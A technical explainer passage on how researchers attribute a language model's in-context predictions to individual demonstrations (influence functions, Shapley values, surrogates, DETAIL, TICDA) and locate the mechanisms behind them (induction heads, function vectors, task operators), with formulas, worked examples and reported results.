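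An explanation that fails when the demonstrations are reordered may still be correct for the original prompt. If a customer asks why a chatbot rejected a particular complaint, the relevant order and template are the ones the chatbot received. If a demonstration was decisive only because it came last, as may happen, the investigator should report its position as part of the cause. Averaging the demonstration's effect over different orders instead measures how much it would contribute if the company reused it in other prompts.

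## Tracing a prediction back to individual demonstrations

After a language model labels the fifth review "positive", an investigator may want to know how much each of the four demonstrations contributed. The investigator can run the model again on altered prompts and compare the answers. It takes less compute to apply the influence function, a formula researchers developed for conventional models, to the hidden states from a single run.

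### Influence functions

In the version that Koh and Liang published in 2017, an influence function gives the rate at which the loss on a test example changes as training example $i$ gets more weight:

$$\mathcal{I} = -\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla^2 L_j.$$

Here $L_{\text{test}}$ and $L_i$ are the losses on the two examples. All derivatives are with respect to the model's parameters, at the values $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples. The terms are easiest to follow from right to left.

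- The gradient $\nabla L_i$ is the pull of example $i$ on the parameters. At $\hat\theta$ the pulls of all the examples cancel out, and extra weight on one of them upsets the balance.
- The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the average loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse turns the pull into a movement of the parameters, which is small in directions where the loss rises steeply.
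- The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{test}}$ converts this movement into a change in the loss on the test example.

A negative result means more weight on the example would lower the test loss, so the example helps. Deleting an example lowers its weight by $1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

The formula fails for demonstrations because they do not change a language model's weights. An investigator could still compute the gradient of the loss on a review such as "The cast is superb" and combine it with the Hessian of the pretraining loss. But the result would estimate how the answer would change if the developer had included the review in pretraining, not how the review affects the answer as a demonstration in the prompt.

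### Removing and adding demonstrations

Deleting a demonstration and running the model again requires no theory of how the model learns. Benihaddadene and colleagues write the leave-one-out effect of demonstration $i$ on a query $x_q$ with the correct label $y_q$ as

$$\Delta_i = L\big(f(x_q; D_{\setminus i}),\, y_q\big) - L\big(f(x_q; D),\, y_q\big),$$

where $D$ is the full set of demonstrations and $f$ is the model. A positive value means that the loss rises without the demonstration, so the demonstration helped.

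Leave-one-out effects can mislead when several demonstrations provide the same evidence. The earlier Bayesian model, which started with a 5% prior on inverted labels, gave "negative" a probability of 14% with no demonstrations, 88% after three inverted demonstrations, and 90% after four. Removing any one of the four therefore lowers the probability by only 2 percentage points, although together they raise it by 76.

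In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) choose fine-tuning data by scoring examples the opposite way. They add one example to a prompt that has no other demonstrations and measure how much easier related tasks become for the model. In the Bayesian model, this method would give each demonstration 22 points instead of 2, because the first inverted label is much more informative than the fourth.

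The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over these possibilities. If $v(S)$ is the model's performance with the set of demonstrations $S$, the value of demonstration $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v\big(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big) \Big],$$

where the sum runs over all orders $\pi$ and $P_i^{\pi}$ contains the demonstrations that precede $i$ in that order. The four inverted demonstrations add 22, 39, 13 and 2 points as they enter the prompt one after another. Since they are interchangeable, each gets the average of 19 points, and the scores add up to the total effect of 76.

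An exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of demonstrations, or 16 runs for four demonstrations and more than a million for 20. DemoShapley (Xie et al., 2025) estimates the values for language-model prompts by sampling orders of the demonstrations, with about $n$ runs per order. The formula also assumes that $v$ depends only on which demonstrations are present, but in a language model it also depends on their order.

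### What else changes when a demonstration goes

Deleting a review from a prompt moves every later review forward and changes what it can attend to. In the two-layer toy model from the previous section, deleting the first review lowers the final score from +0.267 to −0.396, a drop of 0.663. The review's own weight accounts for 0.457 of that drop. The remaining 0.206 comes from the other reviews, mainly because the negative review that was second moves into first place and its weight rises from 0.257 to 0.521.

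Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, avoid part of this problem by masking tokens instead of deleting them. They give each token $j$ a number $w_j$ between 0 and 1, and the output of every attention head becomes

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} (1-w_j)\, e^{a_{tj}}\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le t} (1-w_j)\, e^{a_{tj}}},$$

where $a_{tj}$ is the attention score before the softmax and $v_j$ is the value vector. At $w_j = 0$ this is ordinary attention, and at $w_j = 1$ the token has no effect on any other. The other tokens keep their original position numbers, so the positional encoding doesn't shift.

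When a review is masked, the attention it received still spreads over the remaining reviews. The toy model has no positional encoding, so masking its first review gives the same score as deleting it, −0.396. Part of a leave-one-out effect therefore comes from the other demonstrations, whether the investigator deletes or masks the text.

### Surrogates fitted to the model's outputs

Instead of removing demonstrations one at a time, an investigator can remove random subsets of them, record what the model does each time, and fit a simple surrogate model to the results. If $s_i$ is 1 when demonstration $i$ is in the prompt and 0 when it isn't, a linear surrogate has the form

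$$F(\mathbf{s}) \approx \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i s_i,$$

and the coefficient $\beta_i$ serves as the demonstration's score. ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a sparse surrogate, in which most coefficients are zero. This suits long contexts where only a few passages matter.

The Bayesian model also shows the limits of a linear surrogate. Fitting one by least squares to all 16 subsets of the four inverted demonstrations gives each demonstration a coefficient of 22.5 points, and the surrogate predicts a 111% probability of "negative" for the full prompt. The coefficient also depends on how the investigator samples the subsets. If each demonstration appears in 90% of the prompts rather than half, the coefficient falls to about 6 points.

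Zhang and colleagues, who developed kernel surrogates, prove a general result that explains this. When demonstrations do not interact, the coefficients of a linear surrogate and influence functions both approximate the rate at which performance changes with each example's weight. Interactions add terms that depend on the sampling probability.

Their kernel surrogate can represent interactions. It predicts the outcome for a new subset from the outcomes for the sampled subsets, giving more weight to similar ones:

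$$g(\mathbf{s}) = \sum_{a=1}^{m} \theta_a \exp\!\big(-\gamma \|\mathbf{s}^{(a)} - \mathbf{s}\|^2\big).$$

The squared distance in the exponent is the number of demonstrations that are in one prompt but not the other. The coefficients $\theta_a$ come from ridge regression. A kernel surrogate has no separate coefficient for each demonstration, so Zhang and colleagues score a demonstration by the average predicted performance of the sampled subsets that contain it. They avoid most of the computation by estimating the model's outputs from gradients, with a relative error of about 0.5% for in-context learning.

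The surrogates were tested on Qwen3-8B by comparing predicted and actual outcomes for different subsets of demonstrations. On the SST-2 film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.37 for the kernel surrogate, 0.33 for the linear one and 0.16 for influence functions. On a reasoning task about coin flips, the figures were 0.54, 0.43 and 0.05, respectively. Allowing for interactions between demonstrations improved the predictions, but even the best surrogate ranked the subsets only moderately well.

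### Estimating removals from derivatives

Liaw and colleagues use their continuous mask to estimate all leave-one-out effects together. Let $\phi(w)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the model's answer, when the mask has the values $w$. For small changes,

$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i b_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, w_i w_j + \cdots$$

Removing only demonstration $i$ sets $w_i$ to 1 and every other entry of $w$ to 0, so the terms that mix different demonstrations are zero and the result is $\phi(0) + b_i + T_{ii} + \cdots$. One backward pass through the network, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives every $b_i$. Finding the $T_{ii}$ without computing the whole matrix $T$ is harder.

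Liaw and colleagues estimate them with random numbers. They draw a vector $g$ whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one, and compute how the gradient changes in the direction $g$, which reveals the vector $Tg$. They multiply entry $i$ of this vector by $g_i$ to get $\sum_j T_{ij}\, g_j g_i$. On average, $g_j g_i$ is 0 when $i$ and $j$ differ and 1 when they are the same, so the expected result is $T_{ii}$. One random vector gives a noisy estimate for every demonstration at once, and averaging over several vectors reduces the noise. (The actual method uses complex numbers, which make the same approach work for higher-order terms.)

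The number of model evaluations this requires is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ for an error of about $\varepsilon$, and does not grow with the number of demonstrations. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes roughly 14 times as many evaluations, and each one takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass because it also computes derivatives. The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with access to the same derivatives can do substantially better.

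Their experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, with a prompt of 12 short passages, of which only the seventh answered the question. They computed the effect of that passage exactly and estimated the rest. The terms shrank over the four orders they measured, which is consistent with stability. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that for 12 passages, removing each in turn may be faster, so the method's benefit for long prompts remains theoretical.

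The table compares the cost of explaining one answer with 20 demonstrations.

| Method | Runs of the model | With 20 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 21 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 1,048,576 |
| Sampled Shapley values, 8 orders | about $8n$ | about 160 |
| Surrogate fitted to $m$ subsets | $m$, unless estimated from gradients | the investigator's choice |
| Sketching | depends on the permitted error | no more than leave-one-out, up to a constant |
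| DETAIL or TICDA | 1 | 1 |

### DETAIL

*DETAIL* applies the influence function to a single run by giving it a new set of parameters. It builds on the proposal that a transformer fits a small model to the demonstrations during the forward pass. Nobody can extract such a model from a large language model, so DETAIL fits its own regression to the hidden states and computes influence on that regression.

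1. Run the prompt through the model once. From a middle layer, take the hidden state at the last token before each label, such as the colon after "Sentiment". For demonstration $i$, call this vector $m_i$. Earlier research suggests that information from a demonstration's words has gathered there by that point, while the label itself comes later and so cannot affect the vector.
2. If speed matters, shorten the vectors by multiplying them by a random matrix.
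3. Write each label as a vector $y_i$ with a one in the place of its class. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the labels from the hidden states, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights.
4. Apply the influence function to the weights of this regression.

The penalty is needed because a hidden state in Llama-2-7b has 4,096 numbers and a prompt may have only 20 demonstrations. Without the penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the labels perfectly.

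Step 4 inverts a square matrix with one row for each number in the hidden state, and the work grows with the cube of that size. The random projection in step 2 makes the matrix smaller. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection to enough dimensions approximately preserves the distances between a small set of points. Reducing the vectors to 1,000 numbers made the computation about ten times faster on a 7-billion-parameter model with little loss in accuracy.

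DETAIL scores each demonstration in two ways. Its influence on the query measures whether it helped with that query. Its self-influence, computed by using the demonstration as its own query, is high when its label differs from the prediction based on the other demonstrations, so this score can flag labels that may be wrong.

### Tests on wrong labels, order and selection

DETAIL replaced the labels with arbitrary letters from A to E in all its tests on language models, so the models had to learn what each letter meant from the prompt. The main models were Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-13b, both released in 2023 and far weaker than current ones.

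To test whether the scores find wrong labels, the researchers built 100 prompts of 20 demonstrations and corrupted four labels in each. Checking demonstrations in order of self-influence found the wrong labels much sooner than checking them in order of leave-one-out effect, which was little better than chance. DETAIL was also about ten times faster. However, the leave-one-out scores measured the effect on a single query, which a wrong label may not affect.

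In a second test, the researchers corrupted the labels of ten out of 20 demonstrations, chosen by their influence on the query. With Llama-2-13b on news articles from AG News, accuracy fell to 17.5% when they corrupted the ten highest-scoring demonstrations, compared with 56.5% for the ten lowest and 38.5% for ten chosen at random. The scores therefore contain information about which demonstrations the model was using.

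To test reordering, the researchers first moved one wrongly labelled demonstration through the prompt and found that it did the least harm near the beginning or the end. They then used self-influence to place suspicious demonstrations there. In prompts with three wrong labels, this raised Vicuna's accuracy from 65.5% to 68.5% on Subj, from 60.7% to 63.0% on SST-2 and from 55.3% to 58.2% on Rotten Tomatoes. They used a different placement rule for SST-2 than for the other two, so the method needs some adjustment for each task. When GPT-3.5 was given the orders computed on Vicuna, it gained 2 to 3 points with three wrong labels and almost nothing with all labels correct.

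The largest gains came from curation, in which the researchers removed the ten demonstrations that helped least on a validation set. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing ten at random. For the GPT-3.5 columns, the demonstration scores again came from Vicuna.

| Dataset | Vicuna, DETAIL | Vicuna, random | GPT-3.5, DETAIL | GPT-3.5, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
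| Subj | 74.7% | 65.4% | 84.2% | 66.0% |
| SST-2 | 60.7% | 46.9% | 81.2% | 61.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 55.5% | 45.7% | 69.0% | 42.0% |
| AG News | 41.2% | 37.9% | 51.5% | 44.7% |

DETAIL also outperformed LIME and integrated gradients, two standard methods that score individual tokens. Adding up their token scores for each demonstration worked about as well as removing demonstrations at random. But on SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, which have only two classes, Vicuna's accuracy after random removal was below the 50% expected from guessing. Its difficulty with arbitrary letters as labels limits what we can conclude about prompts with ordinary labels, which a model can answer partly from pretraining.

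### TICDA and a worked example

TICDA applies the same idea to tabular foundation models. Benihaddadene and colleagues fit a ridge regression to the vectors that the network computes for the labelled rows, and assume that these vectors stay the same when one row goes. The influence of demonstration $i$ on query $q$ is then

$$s_{iq} = \big(m_q^{\top} H^{-1} m_i\big)\,\big(r_q^{\top} r_i\big), \qquad H = \sum_j m_j m_j^{\top} + \lambda I,$$

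where each residual $r$ is the regression's prediction minus the true label. The first bracket measures how similar the demonstration is to the query, after allowing for the other demonstrations. The second is positive when the regression errs in the same direction on both, in which case more weight on the demonstration would also correct the error on the query. A positive score means that the demonstration helps.

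Suppose three demonstrations have a single feature with the value 1, and their labels are 1, 1 and −1. The query also has the feature 1, and its correct label is 1. With $\lambda = 1$, $H$ is $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$. The regression weight is the sum of each feature times its label, divided by $H$, so it is $(1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0.25$. The regression predicts 0.25 for everything, and its residuals are −0.75, −0.75 and 1.25 for the demonstrations and −0.75 for the query. Each of the demonstrations with label 1 has an influence of

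$$\frac{1}{4} \times (-0.75) \times (-0.75) \approx 0.14,$$

and the one with label −1 has an influence of $\frac{1}{4} \times (-0.75) \times 1.25 \approx -0.23$.

We can check these estimates by refitting the regression with one demonstration left out at a time. The loss is half the squared error, so the original loss on the query is $0.75^2/2 = 0.281$.

| Demonstration removed | New weight | New loss on the query | Actual change | Estimated change |
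|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 (either one) | 0 | 0.500 | +0.22 | +0.14 |
| Label −1 | 0.667 | 0.056 | −0.23 | −0.23 |

Both estimates have the right sign. The one for the label −1 is almost exact, but the other is about a third too low. An influence function assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as an example's weight falls, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as removing one of only three examples.

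Benihaddadene and colleagues derive a formula that gives the exact change for a ridge regression without refitting it. The size of the correction depends on a demonstration's leverage, $h_i = m_i^{\top} H^{-1} m_i$, which lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.25 in this example. Leverage is low on average when a table has many more rows than the vectors have dimensions. It approaches 1 when there are fewer examples than dimensions, as in the prompts that DETAIL was built for. At a leverage of 0.9, removing a demonstration changes the loss on that demonstration by 55 times the estimated amount. DETAIL's scores may still rank the demonstrations usefully, but their sizes don't reliably estimate the effect of removal, even for the regression.

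### The test on 38 datasets

Benihaddadene and colleagues compared the methods on 38 classification datasets, using up to 4,096 labelled rows as context for two tabular models, TabDPT and TabICL. They measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between a method's scores and the leave-one-out effects, which they obtained by removing each row in turn. They also corrupted 20% of the labels and scored how well each method found them, on a scale where a random ranking would get 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1.

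| Method | Faithfulness, TabDPT | Faithfulness, TabICL | Wrong labels, TabDPT | Wrong labels, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (reference) | (reference) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| DemoShapley | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| DETAIL | −0.06 | −0.11 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| TICDA | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

TICDA took about two to three seconds, while the methods that rerun the model took hundreds of times longer. DETAIL was equally fast, but its scores were almost unrelated to the leave-one-out effects.

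This result does not show that DETAIL fails on the language-model prompts it was designed for. The two methods differ mainly in how they define a demonstration's loss. TICDA uses only the regression's error on that demonstration, while DETAIL adds the entire penalty on the weights, so its score estimates the effect of removing the demonstration and the penalty together. The penalty adds the same quantity to every demonstration's gradient. In the worked example, TICDA's gradients are −0.75, −0.75 and 1.25, and DETAIL adds $\lambda \times 0.25$ to each, giving −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Its scores for the query become 0.06, 0.06 and −0.19 (up to a constant factor). The ranking stays the same here, but Benihaddadene and colleagues prove that it can change.

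They also ran DETAIL with $\lambda = 10$, whereas the original experiments used 1 for most tests on language models and $10^{-9}$ for finding wrong labels. In a table with many more rows than dimensions, the added quantity shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$ does, while the errors on individual rows do not, so the two methods would give nearly the same scores at $\lambda = 10^{-9}$. The comparison is therefore a fair criticism of DETAIL's formula but a harsh test of the method as its developers used it.

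TICDA's faithfulness of 0.67 on TabICL is for self-influence, which concerns how well a row fits with the rest of the table. When Benihaddadene and colleagues measured influence on a set of queries instead, faithfulness fell to 0.33, although they could still use the scores to find wrong labels almost as well (0.86 compared with 0.89). Explaining a particular prediction requires influence on the query, which is the less faithful of the two measures.

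### Does the surrogate explain the model or only itself?

The scores from DETAIL and TICDA describe how a regression responds to its data. They explain the original model only if that model responds in a similar way.

One reason to doubt DETAIL and TICDA is that they fit their regressions to the labels in the prompt. ContextCite and kernel surrogates are fitted to the model's outputs, so if the model ignores a demonstration, a good surrogate will too. Suppose a small language model is given four reviews with inverted labels but, like the small models in Wei and colleagues' experiments, ignores the inversion and classifies "I laughed from start to finish" as positive. A regression on its hidden states may still learn the inverted rule and predict "negative". Its influence scores would then explain an answer that the model did not give. Replacing the labels with arbitrary letters makes this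 mismatch less likely. Before trusting the scores on an ordinary prompt, an investigator should at least check that the regression and the model give the same answer to the query.

The regression can match the network's prediction and still respond differently when a demonstration is removed. Benihaddadene and colleagues describe how to measure this difference in two stages. The first stage removes a demonstration, reruns the network on the rest and refits the regression, which shows how much error comes from assuming that the hidden states stay fixed. The second compares the refitted regression with the network's own prediction to show what the regression misses. Both stages need a new forward pass for each demonstration removed, so they are practical only for a sample.

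They carried out part of this check on TabICL. Removing one row from a context of 512 changed the vectors of the remaining rows by a median of 2.9%, and removing one from 4,096 changed them by 0.5%. They conclude that treating the vectors as fixed is reasonable in large tables. But the direct effect of one row on the regression also shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rows, so a small change in the vectors may not be small compared with the effect being measured. The correlations with leave-one-out, which range from 0.33 to 0.79 depending on the model and the type of score, are better evidence. A prompt with 20 reviews is also far smaller than any context in this check, so each review makes up a much larger share of it.

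Success at curation is only limited evidence of faithfulness. Removing the 20% of rows that scored worst under TabICLv2 from partly mislabelled tables raised the balanced accuracy of TabPFN-3, a different network, from 59.0% to 65.0%. DETAIL's scores also transferred from Vicuna to GPT-3.5. Such transfer is useful for cleaning data, since a wrong label is wrong for any model, but it suggests that the scores partly measure the quality of the data rather than how a particular model used it.

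An experiment with DETAIL supports the same conclusion. It averaged Vicuna's hidden states with vectors from an unrelated text-embedding model. Accuracy after curation was slightly higher on three of the four datasets and slightly lower on the fourth, with all differences close to the margin of error. The scores were about as useful when half their input came from another model, so their usefulness doesn't prove that they describe what happened inside Vicuna.

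Comparing scores with leave-one-out effects tests faithfulness more directly, but it has limits. Shapley values are designed to measure something different, so DemoShapley's correlation of 0.65 on TabICL is not necessarily a failure. When several demonstrations carry the same evidence, scores can match the leave-one-out effects perfectly and still miss the demonstrations' combined effect. A fuller test would also remove groups of demonstrations, as DETAIL did when it compared removing the ten highest-scoring demonstrations with removing the ten lowest-scoring.

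### Where order enters

Although DETAIL is meant for prompts, where order matters, its regression treats the demonstrations as an unordered set. In the notation of the worked example, the weights are

$$\hat\beta = \Big(\sum_i m_i m_i^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_i m_i\, y_i^{\top}.$$

Neither sum depends on the order of its terms, so shuffling the pairs $(m_i, y_i)$ leaves the weights and scores unchanged. Order can matter only if it changes the hidden states, which it usually does in a language model.

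For example, suppose the model doubles the feature of whichever demonstration comes last, so the three features are 1, 1 and 2. If the labels in order are 1, 1 and −1, the regression weight is 0 and the demonstration with label −1 has an influence of −0.29 on the query. If that demonstration comes first instead, the regression weight is 0.29 and the demonstration's influence is only −0.13. The demonstration is more than twice as harmful in last place, and the regression reflects this because the hidden states change with the order.

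It would miss an order effect that arises after the layer from which DETAIL takes the hidden states. For example, an attention head in a later layer might give the last demonstration extra weight when the model answers the query. The hidden states in the middle layer would stay the same, and so would the scores, even though the model relied mostly on that demonstration. An investigator can look for such effects by computing the scores and the leave-one-out effects for several orders and checking whether they change together.

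## Finding the heads and vectors that carry the task

Scores for the four reviews show which demonstrations mattered, but not which parts of the network turned them into an answer. To look for those parts, researchers disable attention heads or copy activations from one run of the model into another, which is called activation patching. Most of this work concerns induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it, and function vectors, which encode a whole task as one pattern of activations.

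### How an induction head completes a pattern

When a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head makes "B" more likely to come next. For example, if the tokens are a start marker, "A", "B", "C" and "A", the head makes "B" more likely as the next token. This requires attention heads in two layers.

1. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the previous token and copies its identity into a separate part of the position's own vector. The vector at B now contains two facts: this token is B, and the one before it was A.
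2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query vector from the current token, the final A. It computes its key vectors from the copied information, so each key describes the previous token. Only the key at B matches.
3. The head therefore attends to B and copies its identity to the final position, which raises the probability that the model outputs B.

A single attention layer could not do this. Before any attention, the vector at B contains no information about the A that precedes it, so an attention head at the final A cannot locate B.

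Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reduce the matching step to one trained number, $\beta$. The attention score is $\beta$ where the copied token equals the current one and 0 elsewhere. One of the five positions matches here, so the attention weight on B is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+4},$$

which is 0.20 for $\beta = 0$, 0.83 for $\beta = 3$ and 0.99 for $\beta = 6$. If A had already occurred three times, followed twice by B and once by C, a head with a large $\beta$ would give B a total weight of 2/3 and C a weight of 1/3. It estimates from the context how often each token follows A.

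Exact matching alone cannot solve the sentiment task. The current token is the colon after the last "Sentiment". Even if a head could distinguish this colon from the ones after "Review", it would find four matches, two followed by "positive" and two by "negative". It would therefore give the two labels equal weight, which narrows the answer to those labels but doesn't identify the right one for the fifth review.

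### The first evidence, from small models

Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads in 2021. Olsson and colleagues then argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads drive in-context learning. They studied small models with one to three attention layers and no feedforward layers. These models became better at using context at the point in training when induction heads formed. Disabling the heads in small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning, and in the attention-only models almost all of it appeared to come from them.

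For models with feedforward layers, Olsson and colleagues called the same evidence "only suggestive". In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from different heads, so removing a head removes its contribution. Feedforward layers can combine the outputs of several heads, which makes the effect of removing one head harder to interpret.

They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. This suits the broad definition, which counts any use of earlier text to predict later text. A model can score well by repeating a character's name from an earlier paragraph, even if it cannot learn a labelling rule from four reviews.

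### Extracting a task as a vector

Around 2023, two groups found they could transfer a task from one prompt to another. Hendel and colleagues took the hidden state at the separator before the answer, such as an arrow or a colon, from a prompt with demonstrations and inserted it into a run on a new query without demonstrations. They called this hidden state a task vector. Todd and colleagues built their function vectors from the outputs of individual attention heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes the procedure, which works as follows for a task such as giving the opposite of a word.

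1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task ("hot → cold, big → small, clean →") and average each head's output over them. Call the average for head $a$ on task $t$ $\bar{a}^t$.
2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that the pairs no longer show the relation.
3. Run the model on each shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ twice, once unchanged and once with the output of a single head replaced by $\bar{a}^t$. The head's score is the increase in the probability of the correct answer $y$, here "dirty":

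$$S(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y].$$

4. Add up the averages $\bar{a}^t$ of the highest-scoring heads. The sum is the function vector, which an experimenter can add to the hidden state in a new run.

If replacing one head's output raises the probability of "dirty" from 5% to 25%, that head scores 0.20. Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to shuffled prompts at a layer a third of the way through the network. In most of their models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

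The method can find a head only if shuffling the answers makes the model perform worse. In a sentiment prompt with ordinary label names, random labels often lower accuracy by just a few points, because the model recognises the task anyway. Any head would then have little accuracy to restore, so every head would score close to zero, including those that help the model recognise the task.

The averaging in step 1 also limits what a function vector can explain. It keeps what the antonym prompts have in common and removes what depended on their particular words. The vector may show how the model represents the task, but it cannot show which demonstrations in a prompt led to a particular answer.

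### Which heads matter for few-shot prompts

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for induction, they gave the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each repeated token, they measured how much the head attended to the token that had followed it the first time. They then took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, each group contains about 20.

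They identified the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy after ablation on 19 others, with 100 prompts per task and ten demonstrations per prompt. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over the task data. Replacing it with zeros could give later layers a kind of input they don't normally receive.

Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped. Seven of the 12 models had no heads in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing heads by their induction score therefore also removes some that carry function vectors.

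In the first experiment, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion, removing the top induction heads except those also in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

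The result reversed when Yin and Steinhardt used the measure from 2022, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as the models got larger. They think earlier work reached a different conclusion mainly because of its choice of measure. The earlier studies also often used small models and did not separate the two kinds of head. In effect, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads for in-context learning in the broad sense, but less for learning from demonstrations.

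Induction may still contribute to few-shot learning. The function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt left intact also had fairly high induction scores, so they may do some matching themselves. Saved training checkpoints of the Pythia models also suggest a connection. Induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads only around step 16,000, yet few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Function-vector heads therefore cannot explain the early gains. Many of them started with high induction scores that later fell, and no head developed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, and they suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

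### What patching and ablation establish

Inserting a function vector when the prompt has no useful demonstrations tests whether the vector is sufficient for the task, while ablating a head tests whether the task depends on it. Positive results on both tests are good evidence that a component matters, at least for the prompts and models in the experiment.

Neither test explains how the model inferred the task. A function vector already contains the conclusion that the task is to give opposites. The experiment shows that later layers use this conclusion, but not how earlier layers derived it from "hot → cold" and "big → small". In the Bayesian example with inverted labels, inserting such a vector would be like setting the probability of inversion to 100%. The model would then answer "negative", as the account predicts, but the experimenter would not learn how much each review had raised that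 probability.

Ablation has the same weakness as leave-one-out scores for demonstrations. Olsson and colleagues point out that their ablations measure only the marginal effect of removing a head. If two heads do the same job, removing just one changes little, just as removing one of four inverted reviews changed little. An investigator could therefore wrongly conclude that neither head matters.

### Tasks that do not fit into one vector

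A function vector adds the same numbers to the hidden state for every query. According to Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Dong and colleagues have proved that additive task vectors are restricted to rank-one predictors. If a task multiplies the input by a matrix, rank one means that every output is a multiple of one fixed vector. A rank-one predictor can't even swap two numbers, because $(1, 0)$ should become $(0, 1)$ and vice versa, and neither output is a multiple of the other.

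Xiong and colleagues propose an alternative. For one attention head at one position, let $u$ be the head's output with demonstrations in the prompt, and $u'$ its output if it could attend only to the rest of the prompt. Let $w$ be the share of its attention that goes to the rest of the prompt, and $b$ the sum of the demonstrations' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. Since attention is a weighted sum,

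$$u = w\,u' + b.$$

For example, suppose a head gives a quarter of its attention to the query and three quarters to the demonstrations, and each value is a single number. If the demonstrations have an average value of 6, then $w = 0.25$ and $b = 0.75 \times 6 = 4.5$. For a query with $u' = 2$, the output is $0.5 + 4.5 = 5$, so the demonstrations raised the output by 3, from 2 to 5. For a query with $u' = 4$, the output is $1 + 4.5 = 5.5$. A fixed vector based on the first query would add 3 to the second as well, giving 7 instead of 5.5.

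The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any prompt and even for an untrained network, as does the implicit weight update that Dherin and colleagues derived. The empirical claim is that $w$ and $b$ vary so little between queries that their averages can replace the demonstrations. In most of their tests, Xiong and colleagues average both over 32 queries. They compute separate averages for each head and each token of the prompt's template, plus one for the words of the query and another for the tokens that the model generates. These averages form the task operator. The model then runs without demonstrations, and the operator adjusts the output of every head.

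The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-8B, with eight demonstrations as the source for every method. GSM8K and MATH500 are collections of maths problems.

| Method | Translation | Uppercase | Reverse | Deduplicate | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 68.8% | 100% | 67.2% | 76.6% | 90.8% | 61.2% |
| No demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 58.8% | 19.0% |
| Task vector | 49.2% | 94.5% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 73.7% | 26.0% |
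| Function vector | 36.7% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 57.0% | 63.6% | 22.4% |
| Task operator | 67.2% | 100% | 60.2% | 65.6% | 78.6% | 50.6% |

Task and function vectors nearly match the demonstrations on converting text to capitals, where the same instruction applies to every query. They do much worse on reversing a sequence, where the output depends on how the parts of the input are arranged. The task operator recovers most of the benefit of the demonstrations in every column, though only about 60% on GSM8K. The table overstates its lead on Deduplicate, because accuracy varies with the choice of demonstrations. Over ten random selections, the operator averaged 63.9% (standard deviation 8.7 points) and the function vector 55.8% (standard deviation 5.8 points).

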